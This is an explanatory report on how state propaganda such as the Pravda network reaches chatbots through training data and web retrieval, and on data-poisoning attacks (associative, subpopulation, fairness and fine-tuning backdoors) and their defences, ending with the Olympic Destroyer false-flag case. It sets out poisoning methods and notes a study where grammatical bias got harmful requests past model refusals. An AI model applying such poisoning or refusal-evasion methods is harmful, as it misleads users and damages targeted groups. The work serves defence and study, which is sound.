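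DFRLab could not test whether any model had absorbed the articles. Its method is to give a model the opening of a known article and see whether the model continues the text word for word. This works best on a large open model that has not been through post-training. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda instead. The model reproduced almost verbatim an RT article from January 2023 about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian Doppelgänger campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The archive also held pages from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, but the ones DFRLab checked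 were empty because those sites load their text with a script, and Common Crawl's program does not run scripts.

DFRLab still predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its own result for Doppelgänger is a reason to doubt that, although text can influence a model even if the model cannot reproduce it.

There is firmer evidence that state propaganda can influence models through their training data, but it concerns China's official media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training set, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on such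 text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

The 6,400 documents were added at the end of training with little other text to dilute them, so that number is a poor guide to the effect of 40,000 Pravda pages scattered through a web crawl. The experiment does show that ordinary-looking political text can change a model's behavior without any trigger. Pravda also lacks the advantage of China's media, which dominated the text in an entire language for decades.

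### Retrieval: the visible route

The evidence for retrieval is more direct because chatbots show links to their sources. Seven of the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 cited Pravda articles, according to the Australian news site The Daily Declaration (2025).

Live web search has changed how chatbots fail. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two rounds of tests on false claims in the news, most of which had no connection to Pravda. In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time and repeated the false claim 18% of the time. A year later, with web search, they never declined, and they repeated the false claim 35% of the time.

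The doubling in the title is based on all questions, including those the chatbots initially left unanswered. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If the remaining answers were sound, the share of all questions that received a sound answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. Search made the chatbots more informative but also easier to mislead.

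### Why the audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. NewsGuard usually asks about each claim in three ways, according to Axios's description of an earlier round. One prompt is a neutral question, another assumes that the claim is true, and the third comes from a "malign actor" who wants disinformation written. That makes 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

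In April 2025 Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions for a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. Four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

Other groups have since tested chatbots on propaganda from a wider range of sources. *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda* reports a study in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, counted citations of sources tied to the Russian state. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a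 sanctioned Russian outlet. Demos researcher Carl Miller summarises the results in *AI Manipulation* (2026).

| Test | What the chatbots got | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda; neutral, leading and malicious prompts | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral yes-or-no questions in English | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
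| ISD, 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions in five languages | 4 chatbots, 300 questions | Almost a fifth of answers cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the outlet's purpose |
| NPR, July 2026 | Claims from Russia, China and Iran; neutral and leading questions in English | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim |

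Much of the gap between NewsGuard's 33.5% and the Harvard study's 5% probably comes from the prompts. A chatbot that handled every neutral and leading question perfectly, but wrote propaganda whenever someone asked for it, would score 33% on NewsGuard's method. Whether a chatbot writes propaganda on request is worth measuring, but it can do so without ever having seen a Pravda article. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately by asking 17 models, with web search switched off, to write posts supporting claims from state-backed campaigns. The share of answers that did not pass the claim on in full ranged from 9.3% for the worst model to 91.0% for the best.

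The subject of the question matters as well. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of claim, and Pravda's presence depended heavily on which kind it was:

- Well-known claims that journalists had already debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine: 0 of 96 answers cited Pravda.
- Five claims from NewsGuard's own test: 14 of 160, or 9%.
- Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories: 20 of 160, or 12.5%.

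So a researcher can raise or lower the headline figure by changing the mixture.

Scoring probably explains less of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that it did not publish its full prompts and coding rules. Their own scoring was lenient in places. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those ten as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 7%, still far below 33%.

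NPR was stricter and counted an answer as a success only if it opened with a correction, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the test questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

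There are also large differences between products that the averages don't show. In the Harvard study, Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, which appeared in 27% of its answers. Grok accounted for the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda. In NPR's test, the AI summaries in Bing, which Microsoft also owns, failed more often than they succeeded. The search engine behind a chatbot may matter as much as the model. According to The Decoder, the August 2025 failure rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection. But the percentages suggest only 30 answers per chatbot, and Claude's three failures in 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 27%.

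The Harvard study and NPR's test were in English, which makes the chatbots look more reliable than they are in some other languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Those rates include refusals to answer, which they counted as failures.

The Demos figure has drawn the same objection as NewsGuard's. *Haversack of RAG*, a security blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but denies that Demos showed anyone rigging websites for AI. According to Miller's summary, 98% of the pages Demos examined let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. That is weak evidence that the pages were designed for AI, because crawlers may copy any website whose owner has not restricted them.

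The Harvard figure is the better guide to how a mainstream chatbot answers a neutral question in English, at least for spring 2025. None of the tests estimates how often real users encounter propaganda, because none sampled real users' questions. Web searches without AI also returned propaganda. In NPR's test, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

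### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. The term comes from research on search engines, but the problem also affects chatbots that search the web. One question in the Harvard study was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Newspapers seldom report that something did not happen, so the pages that best match the question are those that make the claim, and the model bases its answer on them. An invented story therefore creates its own data void, which lasts until a fact-checker writes about it. Until then, an attacker who supplies most of the text on the subject can influence the chatbot's answer.

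Some languages have voids on almost every topic. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured how much of a large multilingual web corpus comes from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, and in both languages governments controlled the editorial line of more than half of that state media content. In English, state media made up only about 0.2% of the crawl in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (With an older classification of the outlets, it rose from 33% to 82%.) The last jump, in late 2024, happened largely because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. Reliable publishers have good commercial reasons to keep their work away from AI companies, but when they do, more of the remaining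 data comes from publishers who give their work away.

Li and colleagues also tested how such a field affects answers. They asked four models, in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them state media articles to answer from. Articles from one country's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English articles aimed at foreigners. Agreement with the reference answers fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2. With Wikipedia articles it rose in 7 of 8 settings, but that comparison is unfair because the reference answers came from Wikipedia. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh sources better.

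### Grooming or voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids rather than grooming. They argue that grooming would have made the network's links appear in answers on many kinds of subjects, but the links appeared only in answers to obscure questions. They add that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, while a campaign designed to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

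This is good evidence about retrieval but poor evidence about training, because a model that had learned a claim in training would tend to repeat it without a link. The timing also made any effect of training hard to detect. Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024, so models in use in April 2025 can have learned little from that site, at least through Common Crawl.

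The argument about obscure subjects is even weaker. A network that copies everything also covers obscure subjects without extra effort, and its operators don't need to know in advance where the voids are. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create voids artificially and that they cannot rule out campaigns aimed at particular questions.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "grooming". The American Sunlight Project defined it by the intention behind it, while the Harvard study looked for an effect. Both sides can be right, because the people behind Pravda may hope to change chatbots in general but succeed only on topics nobody else has written about. Lawfare, a US publication on security and law, distinguishes grooming from laundering, in which a false story passes through so many outlets that it reaches chatbots as a by-product.

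The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers should block the sites if grooming is the problem, but if voids are, someone has to write reliable pages on the topics that lack them. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others that supports writing these pages. According to this work, AI tools err more often where dubious sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, and fact-checks that enter a model's training data may improve its answers considerably. Neither remedy costs much, and developers can try both without settling the dispute first.

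### What monitoring can detect

A network of this size is easy to find. VIGINUM grouped the sites by their shared technical features, and a researcher can look for common hosting, page templates and registration details. A match on several of these is much stronger evidence than a match on one, which may be a false alarm because thousands of unrelated sites can share a host or a template.

Timing also helps with detection. According to Aksyonova, the Finnish company CheckFirst and DFRLab found that material from Russian sources quickly reappeared on hundreds of identical sites. But news agency stories also appear in hundreds of newspapers within minutes, so a program that looked only for bursts of identical text would flag the ordinary press. It would also miss translated copies, which can be detected by comparing meaning across languages.

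Chatbot operators can check the links in their chatbots' answers against lists of known propaganda sites. NPR did this from outside with databases from CheckFirst, the French government and others. The check shows which sources a chatbot finds, but simply counting the links exaggerates the harm because many answers cite a propaganda site to refute it. Still, in NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

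Links also do not always show where an answer came from. According to NPR, a study at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

Regular test questions come closest to measuring what users would see. Each question should be asked several times, because a chatbot's answers vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated the same question to Gemini, its answers differed in 17% of comparisons on whether they supported the false claim. For the other three chatbots, the figure was 3–4%. The questions should cover several languages. They should also stay the same from one round to the next, with new ones added separately, so that changes in the chatbot can be distinguished from changes in the test. The set should also include some true but surprising claims, to detect a chatbot that has started to deny everything.

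Developers can remove the sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde used lists of domains linked to propaganda, including those banned by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian text. This must also have removed accurate Russian reporting on the war. The deletion could leave a void in the model's training data on the subjects where propaganda is most common, so a chatbot built on the model would depend more on what it retrieves.

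### What laundering hides

Checking a chatbot's sources against a list of bad domains misses claims that a trusted site has repeated. According to EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project on Russian disinformation, Wikipedia has quoted sources in the Pravda network. A chatbot can retrieve such an article and cite Wikipedia, so the operator's log records one of the most trusted sites on the web. Filters on training data have the same gap, since removing every Pravda page leaves the Wikipedia article in place.

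Wikipedia's references are public, so a defender can use a program to search them for listed domains. This works only while a reference links to one of those domains. If an editor reads a claim on a Pravda site but cites a newspaper that copied it, the search will miss the connection.

Operators can also do the laundering themselves. Demos traced the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material in chatbot answers to 437 different links on sites that repeated one another. According to Miller, this made one source look like many. It will mislead a chatbot that treats agreement between sites as confirmation, as well as a careful user who checks a second link. In an example from the ISD study, reported by Euronews (2025), DeepSeek quoted VT Foreign Policy, a news site that ISD's researchers said spreads content from Russian propaganda groups. The fake *Le Point* story went further by using the name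 of a real magazine. To catch such cases, monitors have to trace the claim to its first appearance, which takes a person much longer than matching a domain.

### The position in late 2026

Public warnings have become more alarming than the measurements. In October, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, warned that Russia is flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles to make them repeat Kremlin narratives as fact, according to *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026). The flood is real, but in the most recent test, conducted by NPR in July, chatbots refuted about three-quarters of the state-backed falsehoods put to them, even though half the questions assumed the falsehood was true.

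Chatbots have been documented retrieving Pravda articles, mainly for obscure questions and in particular products. Researchers could now also run the decisive experiment on whether Pravda influences models through training. Many Pravda pages entered Common Crawl during 2025, so researchers could run the recitation test, for which Llama was too old, on a large open model trained on those crawls. They could then ask the model about Pravda's claims with web search switched off, in English and in smaller languages, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the same text without the Pravda pages.

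## Planting a false link in training data: associative poisoning

Associative poisoning changes how often two features occur together in a training set without changing how often either occurs on its own. A model trained on that set can learn a link that does not exist in the world. The attack relies on shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Most shortcuts arise by accident, but this attack creates them deliberately. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with formally defining a shortcut as a decision rule that works on benchmark data but fails when conditions change.

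### A model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In more than 99.9% of cases, a separate model correctly identified which of the two an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. A pneumonia model could therefore do well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

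To test this, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

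| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC on patients in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the link between pneumonia and hospital grew stronger, the model performed better on patients from the original hospitals and worse on patients from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the decline there is uncertain, but the gap in performance between the original hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in every unbalanced set. Anyone who monitored accuracy only on the original hospitals' patients would have seen an improvement.

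### Exploiting a bias or creating one

A shortcut is one source of algorithmic bias, a systematic error or preference in a system's outputs. An attacker can look for a bias the model already has or alter the training data to create one.

Language models have biases of this sort. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) found that they associate grammatical patterns with subject areas, and that the pattern can override what the words mean. The effect appeared in OLMo-2, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o. In a case study, exploiting it got harmful requests past the refusals of two of these models without any change to their training.

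Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, exploited an image filter that separates indecent pictures from normal ones. They searched for a visual overlay that would push the filter towards "normal" for faces from one group and "indecent" for faces from another. With the overlay, the filter's output distinguished black faces from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy in three runs. For age and gender, accuracy was only 64–66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

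The attacker can use someone else's computer for free and blame a third party. The filter still works normally for its other users, and a state that wanted to sort faces could easily train a better model. The search took about ten million queries, which would be detected on a service with usage limits. But Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own machine, and an attacker with a downloaded copy could do the same unobserved.

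Creating a bias requires access to the training data. In return, the attacker does not have to alter anybody's inputs afterwards.

### How the attack keeps each total fixed

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) introduced the attack for models that generate images. The attacker knows the training set but not the model or how its developer will train it. The attacker alters some records before the developer collects them, perhaps by contributing to a crowdsourced dataset, publishing a doctored one or working as an insider. The attacker aims to change the link between two chosen features without changing anything the developer is likely to check.

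Suppose a training set has 1,000 portraits. Half show a hat, half show glasses, and the two features are independent. The attacker replaces 100 portraits that show only a hat with 100 that show both, and 100 that show only glasses with 100 that show neither.

| Portraits with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hat and glasses | 250 | 350 |
| Hat only | 250 | 150 |
| Glasses only | 250 | 150 |
| Neither | 250 | 350 |
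| **Hat, total** | **500** | **500** |
| **Glasses, total** | **500** | **500** |

Each total is the sum of one group that gained 100 portraits and one that lost 100, so it cannot change. The same holds for any pair of yes-or-no features, however common they are.

Two measures show what did change. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the features are independent. If *p* and *q* are the shares of portraits with each feature and *r* is the share with both:

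correlation = (*r* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Before: (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0

After: (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.4

Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the other. For each of the four combinations, it compares the actual share *P*(*x*, *y*) with the share expected if the features were independent:

mutual information = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

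Before, every ratio is 1 and the sum is 0. After:

2 × 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.25) + 2 × 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.12 bits

A value of 0.12 bits is far below the maximum of 1 bit for two evenly split features, but it means the chance that a person in a hat also wears glasses has risen from 50% to 70%.

Mohus and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make any two linked features independent. In medical data, that could hide a real connection between a drug and a side effect. The attack lowers the mutual information between the two features, so a defender who watches only for increases would miss it.

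### What the image generators learned

The proof covers the training set, so Mohus and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce the planted link. They used two datasets, CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, and Recipe1M, which pairs food photographs with recipes. They trained two kinds of image generator, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each combination. They then used other models to detect which features appeared in the generated images.

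| Linked features | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla and baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

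All six changes were statistically significant and in the intended direction, though the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. In Diffusion-GAN, the mutual information between open mouths and lipstick rose from about 0.01 to 0.17 bits. The attack was less reliable on continuous features, such as the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture. Only one of six attempts with Diffusion-GAN had a significant effect on the link, and an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue in DDPM-IP weakened it.

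The strongest version of the attack was far from subtle, because linking high cheekbones with being male as closely as possible would mean replacing 70,170 of 121,599 training images (58%). The resulting correlation in the training data would be above 0.9, more than twice the correlation measured in the generated images. Mohus and colleagues attribute such losses to imperfect copying by the generators and to errors by the models that classified the images.

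The attacker would also need a source of replacement images. The researchers drew theirs from a held-out fifth of the collection, about 40,500 images, so 70,170 replacements would have to include many repeats. An ordinary duplicate filter would detect these repeats unless the attacker had a large supply of new portraits to use instead.

Mohus and colleagues measured output quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and training images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was significantly worse in two of the six combinations, significantly better in one and not clearly different in the other three. The two that got worse were the Diffusion-GAN portrait models, where the attack had its largest effects. The researchers still describe the quality as essentially unchanged, and they rightly point out that a real victim would have no clean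 model for comparison.

The researchers also found no significant change in how often each feature appeared in the generated images, but this was a weak test. In one set of twenty portrait generators, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with about 45% in the training data. Differences that large between models would hide a shift of several percentage points. The attack provably cannot be detected from single-feature totals in the training data, but the evidence that it cannot be detected from those totals in the output is weaker.

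### Why a few hundred records are not enough

Mohus and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on open mouths and lipstick when the attacker controlled 10% of the training data, or about 12,000 images, but not when the attacker controlled 5%. The 250-document backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted relied on a rare trigger, whereas mouths and lipstick occur in thousands of clean portraits, each of which counts against the planted link.

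If two features are uncorrelated and each occurs in half the data, an attacker who replaces a share *s* of the records can raise their correlation from 0 to at most 2*s*. In the hat example, replacing 20% of the records raised it to 0.4. According to *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned data, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains. Replacing that share would shift the correlation by at most 0.0002.

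An attacker can create a stronger correlation by choosing rare features. If each occurs in only 0.1% of the data, the same 0.01% could produce a correlation of 0.05. Languages with little text online give an attacker the same advantage. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources and filters also make attacks easier to plan.

No published investigation has documented a hybrid actor using associative poisoning or the attacks on particular groups described below. Military writing on the subject is speculative. Shaza Arif (2025), writing in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, discusses how poisoning could make sonar systems confuse friendly and hostile ships, but gives no case of this happening.

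### Attacks on one group

An attacker who cannot change a whole dataset may still be able to dominate a small part of it. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks intended to make a model fail for one group while working normally for everyone else. The attacker cannot see the training data but has similar data and can add records to what the developer collects. The attacker chooses a group, either by recorded attributes such as age and race or by using a program to find clusters of similar items, and then adds examples from that group with the wrong label.

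They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Adding 126 mislabelled images to a training set of 25,000 raised the error rate on one cluster to 74%. For the five worst-hit clusters out of 100, accuracy on all other images fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. These results show what an attacker could do by choosing a target well, rather than the damage to a typical cluster.

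In another test, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the attacker added two false records for every genuine one from Black women who had finished high school, the model's accuracy for that group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Such false records are rare in the dataset as a whole but make up most of the data about the targeted group.

This also makes defence hard. If an algorithm decides how to treat each group from that group's data alone, and most of that data is false, it has no way to identify the correct labels. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for a dataset of *n* records in *k* groups, some attack with at most *n*/*k* records will change what such an algorithm learns more than half the time. The proof doesn't cover defenders with access to verified data from another source. Real models also did better than the theory might suggest,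 and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when false records outnumbered genuine ones two to one.

On a face dataset, an existing defence that looks for unusual patterns of activity inside the model found all the poison. But it also removed about a quarter of the training data, and the damage to the group fell only from 22 to 19 percentage points. Another defence found 45% of the poison, and the damage rose to 29 points, possibly because it also removed genuine examples from the group.

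Later work has focused on which groups are vulnerable. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences between groups in the same census data, even with stronger attacks. A defender therefore cannot test a few groups and assume that the rest are equally safe. *Fragile Giants* (2024) continues this research and stresses that the attack targets a whole distribution, so it also affects people the attacker has never heard of if they resemble the group.

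An attack on a language model can target a task instead of a group of people. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that add a few poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set so that the model inserts chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it does a certain task. An attack succeeds only if the content appears reliably in that task and rarely in others. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for auditing fine-tuned models for this kind of attack.

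Fairness poisoning tries to widen the gap between groups. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) targeted gender in models trained on data about credit, drug use and repeat offending. Their method trains a stand-in model, finds real records where its prediction doesn't follow the person's gender, and adds copies of those records with labels that follow gender. Repeating this teaches the victim's model to decide by gender.

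Chan and Tong compared how often the model gave a positive decision to men and women with the same true outcome, and took the largest difference as the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across twelve combinations of dataset and model, the gap grew by between 0.16 and 0.83, and in four it reached the maximum of 1. But the attacker had added as many false records as genuine ones, and accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points. Chan and Tong argue that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness. With this many false records, however, ordinary accuracy checks would catch most of these attacks, and the attack that reduced accuracy least also widened the gap least.

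Other researchers have since studied collaborative training, in which participants keep their data and send only changes to a shared model. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack in this setting that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. FairFed, an existing defence, did not contain the attack. *Fairis* proposes a new rule for combining the participants' changes, designed to limit any one participant's influence.

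### Comparing pairs of features

Screening examples one at a time does little against associative poisoning because each portrait can be genuine and correctly labelled. Mohus and colleagues suggest calculating the mutual information for every pair of labelled features and investigating the pairs with the most extreme values. The developer would then break suspicious links by resampling or relabelling the data. However, many strong links are real. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the test would probably flag the link between lipstick and being male before any link an attacker had planted. It would also miss a link that the attacker had erased, since independent features don't stand out.

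Both problems are easier to solve with a trusted reference set, which is data that the defender has checked and kept out of outsiders' reach. A program compares how often each pair occurs together in the new data and in the reference set. A natural link should appear in both, while an erased link should appear only in the reference set.

A dataset with *m* features has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so 100 features give 4,950 pairs. If the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, it raises about 50 false alarms. If the attacker has planted one link and the test finds it, only about one alarm in 51 is correct.

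The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the defender flags a pair only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in about 99,000 tests (0.05/4,950 ≈ 0.00001). The correction lowers sensitivity, which a larger reference set can restore. As a rough guide, catching a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.2 nine times out of ten takes about 370 reference records at the 1% threshold and about 810 after the correction. Catching a rise to 0.02 takes a hundred times as many.

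The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction than Bonferroni, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. It helps most when many pairs have really changed. If an attacker changed only one pair, the two corrections are about equally strict.

Neither correction deals with differences that have nothing to do with an attack. Thousands of pairs may differ because the new data comes from another country, period or type of camera. The X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH would have failed almost any such comparison. An alarm shows only that a link has changed, so someone still has to find out why.

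The calculations themselves take little computing time. Mohus and colleagues call the growth in computation exponential, but for pairs it is only quadratic, and a computer can quickly count the 4,950 pairs that 100 features make. Larger combinations take more work, since the same 100 features make 161,700 groups of three. An attacker could in principle link three features while leaving every pair independent, for instance by making the third appear only when exactly one of the other two does.

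### Links nobody has labelled

Labels are the larger expense, because a program can only compare features that someone has recorded. An attacker can choose a feature that nobody has thought to record, such as background brightness. Zech and colleagues found an accidental case. A model could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy, and the researchers learned why only when they looked at the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

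Explanation tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, can help people notice false links. Arif cautions that they make a model more transparent but no more robust. Researchers can check the tools on artificial data where they know the answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a dataset in which the correct class depends on the brightness of a small red square, but the brightness of the background has been deliberately linked to the class, so a useful tool should point to the background.

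Defenders can also use the attackers' clustering method. They group trusted examples by how the model represents them internally, then compare the error rate in each cluster with that of an earlier, trusted model. This can reveal damage to a group that has no name or label, provided the trusted examples include enough of that group. As another check, Cerreta and Costa recommend changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the model's answers shift consistently in one direction.

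Testing on data from elsewhere exposed the hospital shortcut without anyone having to label the metal markers. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the outside data may contain the same shortcut, in which case the model passes the test. A defender whose provenance records show who supplied each item can choose test data from a supplier who contributed nothing to the training set, but this would not help if the attacker had supplied both datasets.

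## False clues that link an attack to the wrong culprit: Olympic Destroyer

An attacker can also plant a false correlation in the evidence a system examines, without changing its training data. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its makers copied a small header from a North Korean hacking group's malware, and a program that compares malware reported a perfect match.

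### What the attack disrupted

The attack came on 9 February 2018, the evening of the opening ceremony. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, the attack shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also stopped the ski gates and lifts at one resort hotel.

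Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It collected passwords from each computer, added them to a new copy of itself and used them to enter the next computer. A component called a wiper then destroyed files on shared drives and left the computers unable to restart. The attackers had administrators' accounts and could have done much more damage. Kaspersky's researchers wondered whether one aim was to see how investigators reacted to false clues.

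### Clues to several culprits

Security companies soon found links to hacking groups in three countries. *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagnères and Mercer, 2018), a paper from Cisco's Talos team, examines these links one by one. Most of the North Korean clues involved the Lazarus Group, which works for the state. Other links were to APT3 and APT10, groups that researchers associate with China, and to NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and that several governments attribute to Russia.

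| Clue in the malware | Suspect | How easily someone else could have left it |
|---|---|---|
| A file name close to those used in a bank theft in Bangladesh | Lazarus | Very easily, because a security company had published the names |
| A similar routine for overwriting files | Lazarus | Easily, because the routine was also public |
| An identical file header | Lazarus | By copying it from a Lazarus sample |
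| 18.5% of its code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | Without trying, because the APT3 tool is based on Mimikatz, a free program |
| A function that generates encryption keys | APT10 | Less easily, because analysts had seen it only in APT10's malware |
| Unused data structures from an attack on Windows | NotPetya's makers | Easily, because they appear in a public demonstration |

### How software infers a common author

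A code-comparison system cuts a program into small pieces, such as functions or runs of bytes. It discards the pieces that are common in harmless software and looks up the rest in a database of older malware, which analysts have sorted by group. The more pieces match, the higher the score. This works because programmers reuse their own code. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* credits the method with several successes, including Google researchers' discovery of a link between the WannaCry ransomware and Lazarus. Six months after the Olympics, *Examining Code Reuse Reveals Undiscovered Links Among North Korea’s Malware Families* (Rosenberg, 2018) used the same method to connect attacks going back to 2009.

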